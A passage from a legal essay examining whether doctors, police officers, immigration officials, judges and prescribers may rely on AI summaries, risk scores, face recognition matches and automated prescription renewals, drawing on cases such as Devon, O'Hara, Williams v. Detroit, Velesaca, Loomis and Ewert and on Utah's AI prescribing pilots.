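This is much the same discretion that the judges in *Devon* refused to give doctors recommending detention. The minister introduced the clause by arguing that remote assessment would bring second opinions sooner and give patients access to doctors from outside their area, according to Hansard's *Mental Health Bill [Lords] (Fourth sitting)* (2025). An MP then raised the same concern about subtle cues, and the minister replied that the Code of Practice would give guidance on when to avoid remote assessment. I infer that section 19 strengthens the existing reading of sections 12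 and 20, because Parliament expressly permitted one kind of remote examination and did not extend that permission to examinations under those sections.

None of this yet applies when a doctor recommends detention. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, the provisions that took effect on 18 February 2026 mainly concern transfers to hospital and conditional discharge. Two more took effect on 6 April, one on human rights duties for some private care providers and the other on reviewing the duty to notify incidents, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*. Camden Council tells its staff not to expect substantial changes before 2027 and to keep working under the 1983 Act and the existing Code.

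### A doctor with an AI summary and a high risk score

Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to consider whether to recommend detaining a woman under section 2. Software has condensed 600 pages of her notes into two. It has also estimated an 11 percent chance that she will seriously harm herself within a month, and labelled this risk "high".

The doctor cannot sign based on those two pages and the score. That follows directly from *Devon*, and *Derbyshire* applies the same rule to renewals. Neither a video call nor a better summary would change this. The doctor would be in much the same position as the doctor in *Hall v Semple*, because the notes are other people's accounts of the patient and the summary only shortens them.

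Suppose the hospital has a chatbot conduct the woman's psychiatric interview, and the doctor reads the transcript. No court has ruled on this. I infer that it fails both requirements in *Derbyshire*, because the doctor was not there and something else carried out the interview. It would probably still fail if the doctor sat silently in the room, though that is less certain, since a doctor can examine someone partly by watching.

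If the doctor signs a recommendation drafted by the software before seeing the patient, the statement that they have examined her is false. These two rulings do not forbid the doctor from examining her first and then correcting and signing the draft, and they do not address who writes it.

The doctor is almost certainly allowed to read the summary before the visit, though this is also an inference. Under the Act, one of the doctors should preferably know the patient already, and a renewal requires consultation with other professionals, so doctors are plainly meant to use information from outside the examination. The summary might mention an overdose that the doctor can then ask about. The hospital could also use the score to decide which patient a doctor should see first, as long as a doctor still examines each patient before recommending detention.

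But reading the summary does not replace the examination. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland expects courts and tribunals to ask whether a doctor really examined the patient or relied on information from other people. A doctor who spends two minutes at the bedside confirming the summary would invite the same question in England.

In the hardest case, the doctor does everything the rulings require. They spend 40 minutes with the woman, who is calm, has a friend staying with her and agrees to see a nurse the next day. The doctor would have let her go home, but recommends detention because of the score. Because the doctor examined her in person, neither *Devon* nor *Derbyshire* gives her grounds for a challenge.

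Any challenge would have to attack the doctor's opinion instead. The recommendation must state that, in the doctor's opinion, the patient meets the conditions for detention. If the doctor thought the patient did not meet them and signed anyway, the statement was untrue. But the score might have changed the doctor's mind, as a worried colleague might have. The rulings do not settle how much weight a doctor may give the score, or whether the doctor must understand how the software produced it.

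The software's figure can understate the risk of leaving a patient at home. Suppose the software was trained on 100 past patients with similar records. Hospitals admitted 60 of them, and three seriously harmed themselves within the month. Of the 40 who stayed at home, eight did. The software reports 11 percent, because 11 of the 100 came to harm. The rate among those who stayed at home was 20 percent, and even that may be too low for this patient if doctors sent home the people they were least worried about. The new test will concern harm "unless" the hospital detains the patient, so the risk without detention will matter more than the average across all patients.

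The argument about missing cues is weaker in law when applied to the notes instead of the patient, because the rule in *Devon* and *Derbyshire* rests on the requirement to examine the patient, and sections 12 and 20 contain no similar requirement to examine the file. It still seems right as advice to doctors, since a doctor who reads only the summary can't know what the software left out, and so can't tell when to open the full record.

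The law is least certain if the woman is already in hospital under section 3 and her clinician wants to discharge her on a community treatment order. Section 17A requires an opinion but does not mention an examination. A clinician who made the order from the summary and the score alone would not clearly break the rule in either case. They would be relying on a gap that Lane deliberately left, and he warned that some patients' circumstances might require the clinician to be in the room.

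## Arrest, preventive detention, immigration custody and sentencing: reaching one's own view

A doctor who recommends detention under the Mental Health Act has to examine the patient, whereas a police officer can arrest a stranger based on what other people have said, as long as the officer personally holds the suspicion the law requires. Like the police officer, immigration officers, sentencing judges and officials who order preventive detention may use information they did not gather, including the output of software, but they have to reach their own conclusions.

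### Arrest: the officer's own suspicion

In 1985 a detective constable in Northern Ireland arrested Gerard O'Hara after a murder. The constable relied on a briefing and had no first-hand knowledge of any involvement by O'Hara. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1984 required the constable to have "reasonable grounds for suspecting" O'Hara of involvement in terrorism, and O'Hara sued, arguing that the constable had none.

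O'Hara lost in the House of Lords in December 1996, but according to Magrath (1996), in *Law Report*, the Lords held that a superior's instruction to arrest someone cannot by itself amount to reasonable grounds. The superior must give the constable some basis for the instruction, such as an informer's report, from which the constable can form a genuine suspicion. A court then asks whether the constable genuinely suspected the person, and whether a reasonable person with the same information would have.

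Lord Steyn's guidance in the case, which a later judgment published by Judiciary NI summarises, is fairly generous to the police. Hearsay can be enough, and the officer doesn't need the evidence that would justify a trial. But the officer must know the information when making the arrest, so a file at the station does not help if nobody told the officer what was in it. The constable, not a superior, must make the decision to arrest. The same test applies to the ordinary power of arrest in England and Wales.

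The briefing in O'Hara's case was barely sufficient, since the trial court heard little about what the constable had learned from it. O'Hara then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no violation in the grounds for his arrest. Its information note, *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001), records that four reliable informants had independently told the police he was implicated.

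Mohamed Raissi's case had the opposite result. Police arrested him in September 2001 during an investigation of his brother, and the arresting officer assumed that more senior officers had good reasons. LCCSA's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008), a case note, reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this basis for arrest as inconsistent with *O'Hara*. It isn't enough for an officer to infer that somebody else must have had reasonable grounds.

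Different statutory wording can change the answer. An earlier Northern Irish emergency power required only that the constable suspect someone of being a terrorist, without mentioning reasonable grounds. In *McKee v Chief Constable for Northern Ireland* (1984), the House of Lords held that a superior's instruction could supply that suspicion, and that the constable "may well not be entitled to question those instructions". So an officer whose tablet displays an instruction to arrest needs to know whether the power they are using requires reasonable grounds for suspicion.

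American law puts less weight on the individual officer. Under the US Supreme Court's rulings in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971) and *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may act on another officer's bulletin without knowing the facts behind it. But the bulletin does not justify the action if the person who issued it lacked sufficient grounds. Someone in the police must therefore have reached a justified belief, even if the officer who acts on the bulletin has not.

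### What a face recognition match adds

Face recognition software compares an image, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Under *O'Hara*, a match can presumably contribute to an officer's suspicion much as an informer's report can. The officer needn't understand the algorithm, just as they needn't know how an informer got every detail. But an alert containing only a name and an instruction to arrest resembles a superior's bare instruction. An officer who assumes the system must have had grounds to suspect the person repeats the mistake made in *Raissi*.

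The strength of a match as evidence depends on the size of the database searched. If software wrongly matches two different faces once in every 100,000 comparisons, a single search of 500,000 people will produce about five innocent lookalikes on average, plus the culprit if he is in the database and the search finds him. The software cannot determine whether he is among the candidates. The error rate of one in 100,000 is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a particular candidate is the culprit.

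A match is also evidence only of identity. To arrest someone without a warrant in England and Wales, an officer must reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary for one of the reasons in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, such as preventing injury or allowing a prompt investigation. Even a perfect match does not show that an arrest was necessary, because the police might have been able to invite the person to an interview instead.

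### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition match. The software had linked his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the surveillance video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked out Williams.

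The contractor's choice was hardly independent evidence, because the software had searched for a face resembling the one in the video and the contractor then looked for the same resemblance. If the software finds an innocent lookalike, a witness is quite likely to choose him too. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and attributes to it every known wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. The four informants in O'Hara's case had at least spoken to the police separately.

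A magistrate also signed off on Williams's arrest by issuing a warrant. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* explains that his lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by omitting information from the application. A magistrate who sees only "a witness identified the suspect" cannot judge how reliable the identification is.

An arresting officer also has less to consider when there is a warrant. LCCSA's *Terence Joseph McGrath v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2001) reports a House of Lords ruling that an officer with no reason to question a warrant may carry it out, even if a court issued it in the wrong name. When there is a warrant, the most important judgments about a match are therefore made by the detective who applies for it and the magistrate who grants it.

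Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The agreement is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The city did not admit liability, and a settlement does not bind other police forces. Still, the agreement sets out what an officer must have besides a match in more detail than anything else in these cases.

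Under the new rules, officers may not arrest someone or request an arrest warrant based on a match alone, or on a match plus a line-up identification. They need further independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. They also may not hold a line-up just because the software produced a name.

Police may run a search only when investigating home invasion or serious violence, including robbery and sexual assault. The shoplifting investigation that led to Williams would not have qualified. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any resulting lead before it goes to the detective.

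The report on the lead must accompany any warrant request, so the magistrate sees it too. It must include the original image and any enhancements, and note features such as poor lighting that make the result less reliable. The examiners must also disclose how many other photographs of the same person the database contains, and when each was taken. If the database holds eight pictures of a man and the software picked out only one old one, its failure to pick out the other seven is some evidence that he is the wrong man.

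The agreement also required an audit of cases going back to February 2017. Auditors had to look for arrests and warrants that were based on a match, with or without a line-up, and lacked independent support. The police had to notify the prosecutor of any the auditors found. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. For four years the police may not weaken the new protections, for example by reducing the number of supervisors who must approve a warrant request.

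### Preventive detention: the authority's own satisfaction

Preventive detention means holding someone to stop them doing something in future, without convicting them of a crime. India's Constitution permits it, and Indian statutes let a district magistrate, police commissioner or government order it if "satisfied" that it is necessary. Courts call this the authority's subjective satisfaction. They check that the authority actually made a prediction and made it properly, but they do not substitute their own.

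In *Jai Singh v State of Jammu and Kashmir* (1985), the police had sent a district magistrate a dossier that began by calling Jai Singh "the subject". The magistrate copied the dossier as the grounds for detention, changing only "the subject" to "you" with his name and address, and "he" to "you". The Supreme Court held that this was non-application of mind, meaning that the magistrate had signed without considering the case, and struck down the detention.

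Copied text is evidence, but not proof, that a magistrate had not reached an independent view, because a magistrate could read a dossier carefully, agree with all of it and copy it to save time. The ruling is a warning to anyone who signs grounds that a language model has drafted from a police file. The model would probably avoid the repetition that exposed the magistrate's copying, but its paraphrase would be no better evidence that the magistrate had thought about Jai Singh.

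*Ameena Begum v State of Telangana* (2023) deals more directly with how an authority reaches its view. Hyderabad's police commissioner had ordered the detention of Ameena Begum's husband as a habitual offender. The Supreme Court quashed the order, largely because the alleged offences were matters for the ordinary criminal law and did not threaten public order. It also drew on earlier rulings to list what courts should check in such cases.

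Several items on the list would apply to a risk score. The authority must consider all the relevant circumstances and must act independently, not at another body's dictation. It must not adopt a policy that stops it from considering each case. A commissioner who detained everyone with a score above 80 would be adopting such a policy, even if 80 was a sensible threshold, but could probably use the threshold to decide which files to read first.

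The material must also have real value as evidence and a "live and proximate link" to the need for detention. This could be difficult to show for a score that depends heavily on arrests from ten years ago. Such a score might be statistically sound across thousands of people but contain no recent information about the person concerned.

In an older case, *Khudiram Das v State of West Bengal* (1974), the court held that the detained person must receive all the basic facts and materials that influenced the authority, except facts withheld in the public interest. If a score affected a commissioner's decision, the commissioner would presumably have to disclose it. A score that the commissioner can't explain would cause a further problem, because the Constitution also gives the detained person the right to make representations against the order, and it is hard to argue against a score of "87 out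 of 100" without knowing where it came from.

If a score turns out to be wrong, a detention order based partly on it may be invalid even when the rest of the file was damning. In *Shibban Lal Saksena v State of Uttar Pradesh* (1953), the government had relied on two grounds and later withdrew one. The court quashed the whole order because it could not know whether the other ground alone would have satisfied the authority. India's Parliament later changed this for orders under the National Security Act 1980, which can now stand on the remaining grounds. None of these four cases involved software, so applying them to scores is an inference, but a small one, because the courts were already dealing with officials who had let somebody else do the predicting.

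### Immigration custody: a tool that could no longer recommend release

When US immigration authorities arrest someone they want to deport, 8 U.S.C. § 1226(a) provides that they "may" detain or release the person while the case continues. To be released under the regulations, the person must satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and are likely to attend future hearings. The government accepted in *Velesaca* that officers have to decide this for each person individually.

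Since 2013, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people. Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, lists the four outcomes it could originally produce: release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. According to the plaintiffs, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, which left detention as the only recommendation. An expert who analysed ICE's data found the same two changes.

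The program kept estimating risk after it could no longer recommend release. Between June 2017 and September 2019, it rated 322 people in the New York office's data as both a low flight risk and a low danger. Officers detained 310 of them (96 percent) without bond, compared with 465 of 874 (53 percent) before June 2017. So even an accurate risk score could fail to help the person it described.

The change for all cases was just as large. The first two rows below come from the expert's evidence in the 2020 case, and the last from a later ruling that Newsday reports.

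| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

ICE argued that it had no policy of refusing release, because a supervisor made the final decision in every case after consulting the program. It added that the program was referring more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained the jump in detention. A high override rate therefore does not prove that officers are exercising independent judgment. If nearly everyone stays in custody, the officers may be applying a blanket rule of their own.

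ICE also said that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. That would have been a good answer if the mix of people had changed abruptly in 2017, but ICE did not claim that it had, and the evidence showed that arrests of people with no criminal background had increased.

Hellerstein found that a no-release policy likely existed, although nobody had produced a written one. The plaintiffs had little chance of winning by challenging individual decisions, because the statute bars courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary judgment on custody. But they could argue that the officers weren't exercising any judgment. Statistics were the best evidence of this, since each detention might have looked reasonable on its own.

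### What happened after the ruling

In March 2020 Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The order excluded anyone whose bond application had already gone before an immigration judge. After a dispute about what the order required, he told ICE to make or remake the remaining custody decisions by 5 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The remedy therefore required a fresh decision but did not guarantee release.

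The plaintiffs soon returned to court. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, their lawyers alleged that ICE was still using the altered program, which also discouraged release by treating long-term residents as high risks. The parties settled in 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* explains that ICE had to consider release in every covered case, train its officers and have them document their assessment of each person.

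On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. In the three years after it took effect, the office had released or set bond for barely one person in a hundred, and he found that it had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply. Anne Venhuizen, one of those lawyers, told City Limits that it "isn't clear" what compliance would look like.

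As her comment suggests, a court can order officers to consider each case and to fill in a form showing that they did, but it can't easily order them to be open to persuasion. A release quota would go too far, since it too would replace individual judgment. Other courts may not be able to try even Hellerstein's original remedy, because the US Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022) that lower courts generally cannot issue injunctions covering a whole class of people under these detention provisions.

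Meanwhile, the government has tried to remove the individual decision for many people. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the authorities had long treated people who entered the country without inspection as eligible for bond under section 1226(a). In July 2025, ICE adopted a new reading of the law, under which another section requires their detention. On that reading, the officer does not decide whether someone is dangerous or likely to flee, so the program's recommendation makes no difference.

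Three judges rejected the new reading in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Cunha v. Freden* (2026). Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha had lived in the United States for about twenty years, ran a small construction business and had no criminal record. The government conceded that he was neither dangerous nor likely to flee, but argued that it had to detain him. The judges held that section 1226(a) applied to him. Two other appeals courts had sided with the government, and on 1 October the Supreme Court agreed to consider the policy, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). If the government wins, *Velesaca* will matter to far fewer people, because officers will have no discretion to exercise over those the policy covers.

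### Sentencing: State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

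Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. He could not check how the program had weighed the facts, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of similar offenders rather than him, and that they took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the program, that the judge had other information about him, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

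The court held that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge met this standard, partly because he said later that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

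These limits are difficult to apply. If a judge may consider a score when deciding whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and the alternative is prison, the score has some influence on whether that person goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits in a separate opinion, saying that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It is not obvious how a judge would tell the difference when sentencing.

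An appeal court also has difficulty telling whether a judge's reasons were independent of the score. A judge who sees three high scores on a bar chart may read the rest of the file looking for signs of danger, find some, and sincerely cite them as independent reasons. If the judge later says the score made no difference, that statement may be honest but mistaken. Requiring independent reasons still helps, because some files contain none, but it mainly catches cases in which only the score supports the decision.

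*Loomis* also requires any sentencing report containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings. These tell the judge that:

- the company's trade secrets prevent it from disclosing how the program weighs the facts or calculates the scores;
- the scores use data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high risk;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
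- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it to help prison authorities with matters such as treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

If 60 out of 100 people in the high-risk category go on to reoffend, a judge who treats all of them as future offenders will be wrong about 40. The warning about groups is therefore a good reason not to treat the category as a fact about the defendant. It is a weaker reason to prefer an unaided guess, because a judge's own impression of someone also rests on experience of other people.

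### Ewert v. Canada: who has to show that the tool works

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, even though the results could affect matters such as his security classification and his prospects of parole.

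The statute required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that any information it used about a prisoner was "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that this duty covered the tools' results and that the service had breached it. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but kept using them without finding out whether they were.

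The most important part of the ruling is that Ewert did not have to prove the tools gave false results for Indigenous people. The Federal Court of Appeal had rejected his claim because he hadn't shown this. The Supreme Court considered it enough that the prison service knew of a credible problem and failed to investigate. This seems right for practical reasons, because the service has the means to run a validation study and a single prisoner does not.

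A good overall result would not have answered his complaint. A tool that correctly classified 80 percent of 9,000 non-Indigenous prisoners and 50 percent of 1,000 Indigenous prisoners would be 77 percent accurate overall, but no better than a coin toss for the Indigenous prisoners. An official who signs a decision about an Indigenous prisoner needs the 50 percent figure, and can't work it out from the score.

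The court declared that the service had breached the statute, but it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not ban the tools. The service had to carry out research and, depending on the results, might have to change the tools or stop using them. The dissenting judges thought the duty concerned accurate record-keeping and did not extend to the validity of a psychological test.

The case also concerned a prison service's statutory duty, not a judge passing sentence, so it does not directly answer the question in *Loomis*. Still, the two courts responded differently to the same gap in the evidence. The Wisconsin court required a warning to the judge about the lack of a local study, while the Canadian court treated the lack of research on Indigenous prisoners as a failure that the prison service had to correct. The Canadian approach is better for anyone who has to sign, because a judge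 who reads that a score may be unreliable for this defendant still does not know whether to adjust it up, down or not at all.

### Do written warnings change anything?

That is also the main objection to the warnings in *Loomis*. A 2017 Harvard Law Review comment argued that they would do little to make judges sceptical, because they don't indicate how serious the criticisms are and judges are under pressure to use the scores. Judges may also stop reading a warning that is the same in every report.

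Experience with face recognition supports the objection. In a letter to the Maryland State Police, the ACLU of Maryland says that in most known wrongful arrests caused by incorrect matches, officers had received a warning and made the arrest anyway. This shows that a warning on its own is a poor safeguard, though it does not establish how often warnings fail, since nobody hears about the arrests that a warning prevented. An officer can sincerely agree that a match is "only a lead", obtain a line-up identification, and then believe that the lead has been confirmed.

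A warning about the individual case might work better than a general one. *Unequal Uncertainty* examines a system that shows every prediction but adds a yellow flag when the model's uncertainty is high, using the risk of reoffending as one of its examples. A judge would see the flag on only some reports, so it would carry some information about the case. But the paper notes that people struggle to interpret information about uncertainty, and it leaves open whether the flag would improve decisions. The flag would also not help when a prediction is wrong but the model's measured uncertainty is low.

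The best reply is that a warning can be useful even if it doesn't change the signatory's mind. A defence lawyer can quote it, and an official who has received it can hardly claim later not to have known the tool's limits. In *Loomis* the warnings also come with a requirement to give independent reasons, which an appeal court can enforce to some extent.

Detroit's settlement keeps the warning that a match is not a positive identification, but goes further. It also requires detectives to find evidence beyond the match and the line-up, even if they ignore the warning. A supervisor or magistrate can check for that evidence without working out what the detective believed.

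## Prescribing, and treating a patient without consent

A doctor who renews a prescription online may have only the answers that software collected, whereas the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had a file, lawyers on both sides and the defendant in front of him, as well as the risk scores. Since January 2026 Utah has been running pilots to test whether software can eventually decide such requests without a doctor, and these help show what a prescriber's signature contributes. The patients in the pilots have asked for their medicine. When a detained patient refuses medicine, English law eventually requires a certificate from a second doctor, and the courts have explained what that doctor must do before signing it.

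### What a prescriber has to judge

Regulation 214 limits who may prescribe in the UK, but does not cover how they should reach the decision. Guidance on that comes mainly from the professional regulators. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, tells them to prescribe only if they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the medicine serves the patient's needs. A doctor who follows a colleague's recommendation must still be satisfied that the prescription is necessary and appropriate. A doctor who signs a repeat prescription is responsible for it even if someone else chose the medicine. These duties presumably also apply when software makes the recommendation.

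Unlike a doctor who recommends detention, a prescriber usually doesn't have to see the patient in person. The Council allows remote prescribing if the doctor can make an adequate assessment that way, but requires a physical examination before a doctor prescribes injectable cosmetics such as Botox.

British law also allows medicines to be supplied without individual prescriptions. Under a patient group direction, a doctor and a pharmacist sign written instructions in advance that specify the medicine, the dose, and which patients may or may not have it. A nurse or another registered professional then supplies the medicine to patients who meet the criteria. This is the nearest British equivalent to a protocol that software could follow, but a registered professional must still check each patient.

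In the United States, state law determines who may prescribe. Physicians can prescribe in every state, but the powers of nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others vary by state. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, proposed to count an AI system as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved it.

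### Controlled drugs: a legitimate medical purpose

American law is stricter about controlled drugs, which include opioids, stimulants and many sedatives. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, a prescription for one is valid only if an individual practitioner issues it "for a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice. The pharmacist has a corresponding responsibility, so they can't treat the prescriber's signature as conclusive.

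In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had prescribed methadone after a cursory physical examination or none. He let patients choose the quantity and charged by the number of tablets. Although he signed the prescriptions himself, he wasn't practising medicine in any ordinary sense.

A secretary may prepare a controlled-drug prescription for the practitioner to sign, and software could presumably do the same. But the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) says the practitioner cannot delegate the judgment that the drug has a legitimate medical purpose. The practitioner must also sign on the day of issue, so they cannot sign blank forms in advance, as some Victorian doctors did with certificates of insanity.

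A practitioner who breaks these rules does not necessarily commit a crime. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors serving sentences of more than 20 years for unlawfully prescribing opioids argued that they had sincerely believed their prescriptions were proper. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the prescriptions were unauthorised, or intended them to be. The court rejected the government's proposal that juries ask whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to comply, but added that a jury may find it harder to accept that a doctor sincerely held a very unreasonable belief.

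*Ruan* therefore gives some protection to a doctor who naively trusts software. Suppose a doctor signs 150 opioid prescriptions a day because a program has marked them all "appropriate". If the doctor believes the program, prosecutors may struggle to prove the state of mind *Ruan* requires, although a jury might infer from the volume that no doctor could believe this. The patient could still sue, and the doctor could still lose the licence to practise or the federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs.

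In 2008, Congress added a requirement that practitioners generally evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The Act is named after Ryan Haight, a teenager who died after buying an opioid online. The patient must be in the practitioner's physical presence for the evaluation, though other professionals may carry out parts of it.

One exception, a pandemic measure, lets practitioners prescribe after a live video call or, in some cases, a telephone call. Its fourth extension runs until 31 December 2026. Another exception, which is permanent, allows up to six months of initial buprenorphine treatment for opioid addiction after a call and a check of the state's prescription records. Both replace the visit with a conversation between the practitioner and the patient, so a patient's conversation with a chatbot would not satisfy either one.

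### What Utah waived

All of Utah's pilots exclude controlled drugs. Even so, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah could waive its own rules but not federal law. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, which makes enforcement less likely but does not change the law.

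The first pilot involves Doctronic, a company whose software interviews patients and decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The state signed the agreement in October 2025 and launched the pilot in January. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software also checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

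Schedule A of the signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out what the state waived:

- Section 15(A) lets the software authorise a renewal to a pharmacist.
- Section 15(B) suspends enforcement of the rules on unlawful conduct, which include the ban on practising without a licence, for renewals within the agreement.
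- Section 15(C) suspends enforcement of certain telehealth rules if the software follows agreed procedures.
- Section 15(D) protects a doctor or other provider who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider.

Another clause exempts the software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, but a doctor who later treats the patient might have less information than after an ordinary consultation. The waivers bind only the state's licensing division, so patients can still sue.

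### Review that shrinks in stages

Each pilot starts with a doctor approving every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. Later, doctors review prescriptions after the software has issued them, and finally they check only a sample.

Doctronic's original agreement required prior approval for the first 250 patients. With about 190 medicines on the list, many could have had only one or two cases each. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and that the office must still approve the move to the next phase. This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence of how the system will perform with blood thinners.

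The second pilot, run by Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Regulators cleared it around the start of April 2026, and patients pay $19 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the software may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

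Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software diagnoses acne and prescribes a new treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open only to adults, excludes severe acne, and limits the software to preapproved topical treatments.

| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Final stage | Agreement needed |
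|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | no figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | next 1,000 requests | monthly sample | over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients | weekly sample | at least 95% |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The table follows ASCO AI in Oncology, except for the agreement rate, which comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also says two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the software must not have missed any of its mandatory stopping conditions.

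All three companies must report regularly to the state, and their reports must include how often doctors agree with the software. Doctronic's monthly report must give separate figures for renewals the software approved and those it denied. The distinction matters because a wrong approval may expose a patient to a dangerous medicine, while a wrong denial may leave them without one they need.

To advance to the next stage, Legion's software must agree with the doctors on more than 98 percent of 250 requests, so it can disagree with them at most four times. If those doctors work for the company, as Doctronic's reviewers do, a fifth objection would stop their own employer from advancing. That is an odd incentive to attach to a safety check, though a conscientious doctor may ignore it.

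Even perfect agreement on 250 cases would not rule out harmful errors. If software makes a harmful error in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 250 is about 8 percent. It could pass the first stage and then make about 100 harmful errors in its next 10,000 renewals. The later reviews are partly meant to catch such errors, but the patient may have taken the medicine by then.

### A doctor's name on a decision the doctor did not make

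In the later stages the software issues a prescription before any doctor has considered the case, but the prescription still goes out under a doctor's name, licence and national identification number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a licensed doctor signs and approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the software.

Under this arrangement, a physician who writes a careful protocol may put more thought into it than a tired colleague puts into the last 40 requests of the evening, and the pharmacist has someone to call. But approving a protocol means judging a type of patient. Approving a prescription requires judging whether this patient is of that type, and in the later stages only the software does that. A British nurse working under a patient group direction would do it in person.

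The state also says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with section 15(D) of Doctronic's agreement. There the licensing division, which would normally enforce those standards, promises not to enforce the rules on unprofessional conduct against someone who is merely the named prescriber.

Section 15(D) gives doctors an incentive not to review the cases they sign. It protects a doctor who never opens the case, but probably not one who reads and approves it, since that doctor has done more than lend a name and so could be disciplined for a careless review. If the signature is meant to make someone answer for the decision, this rule undermines that purpose.

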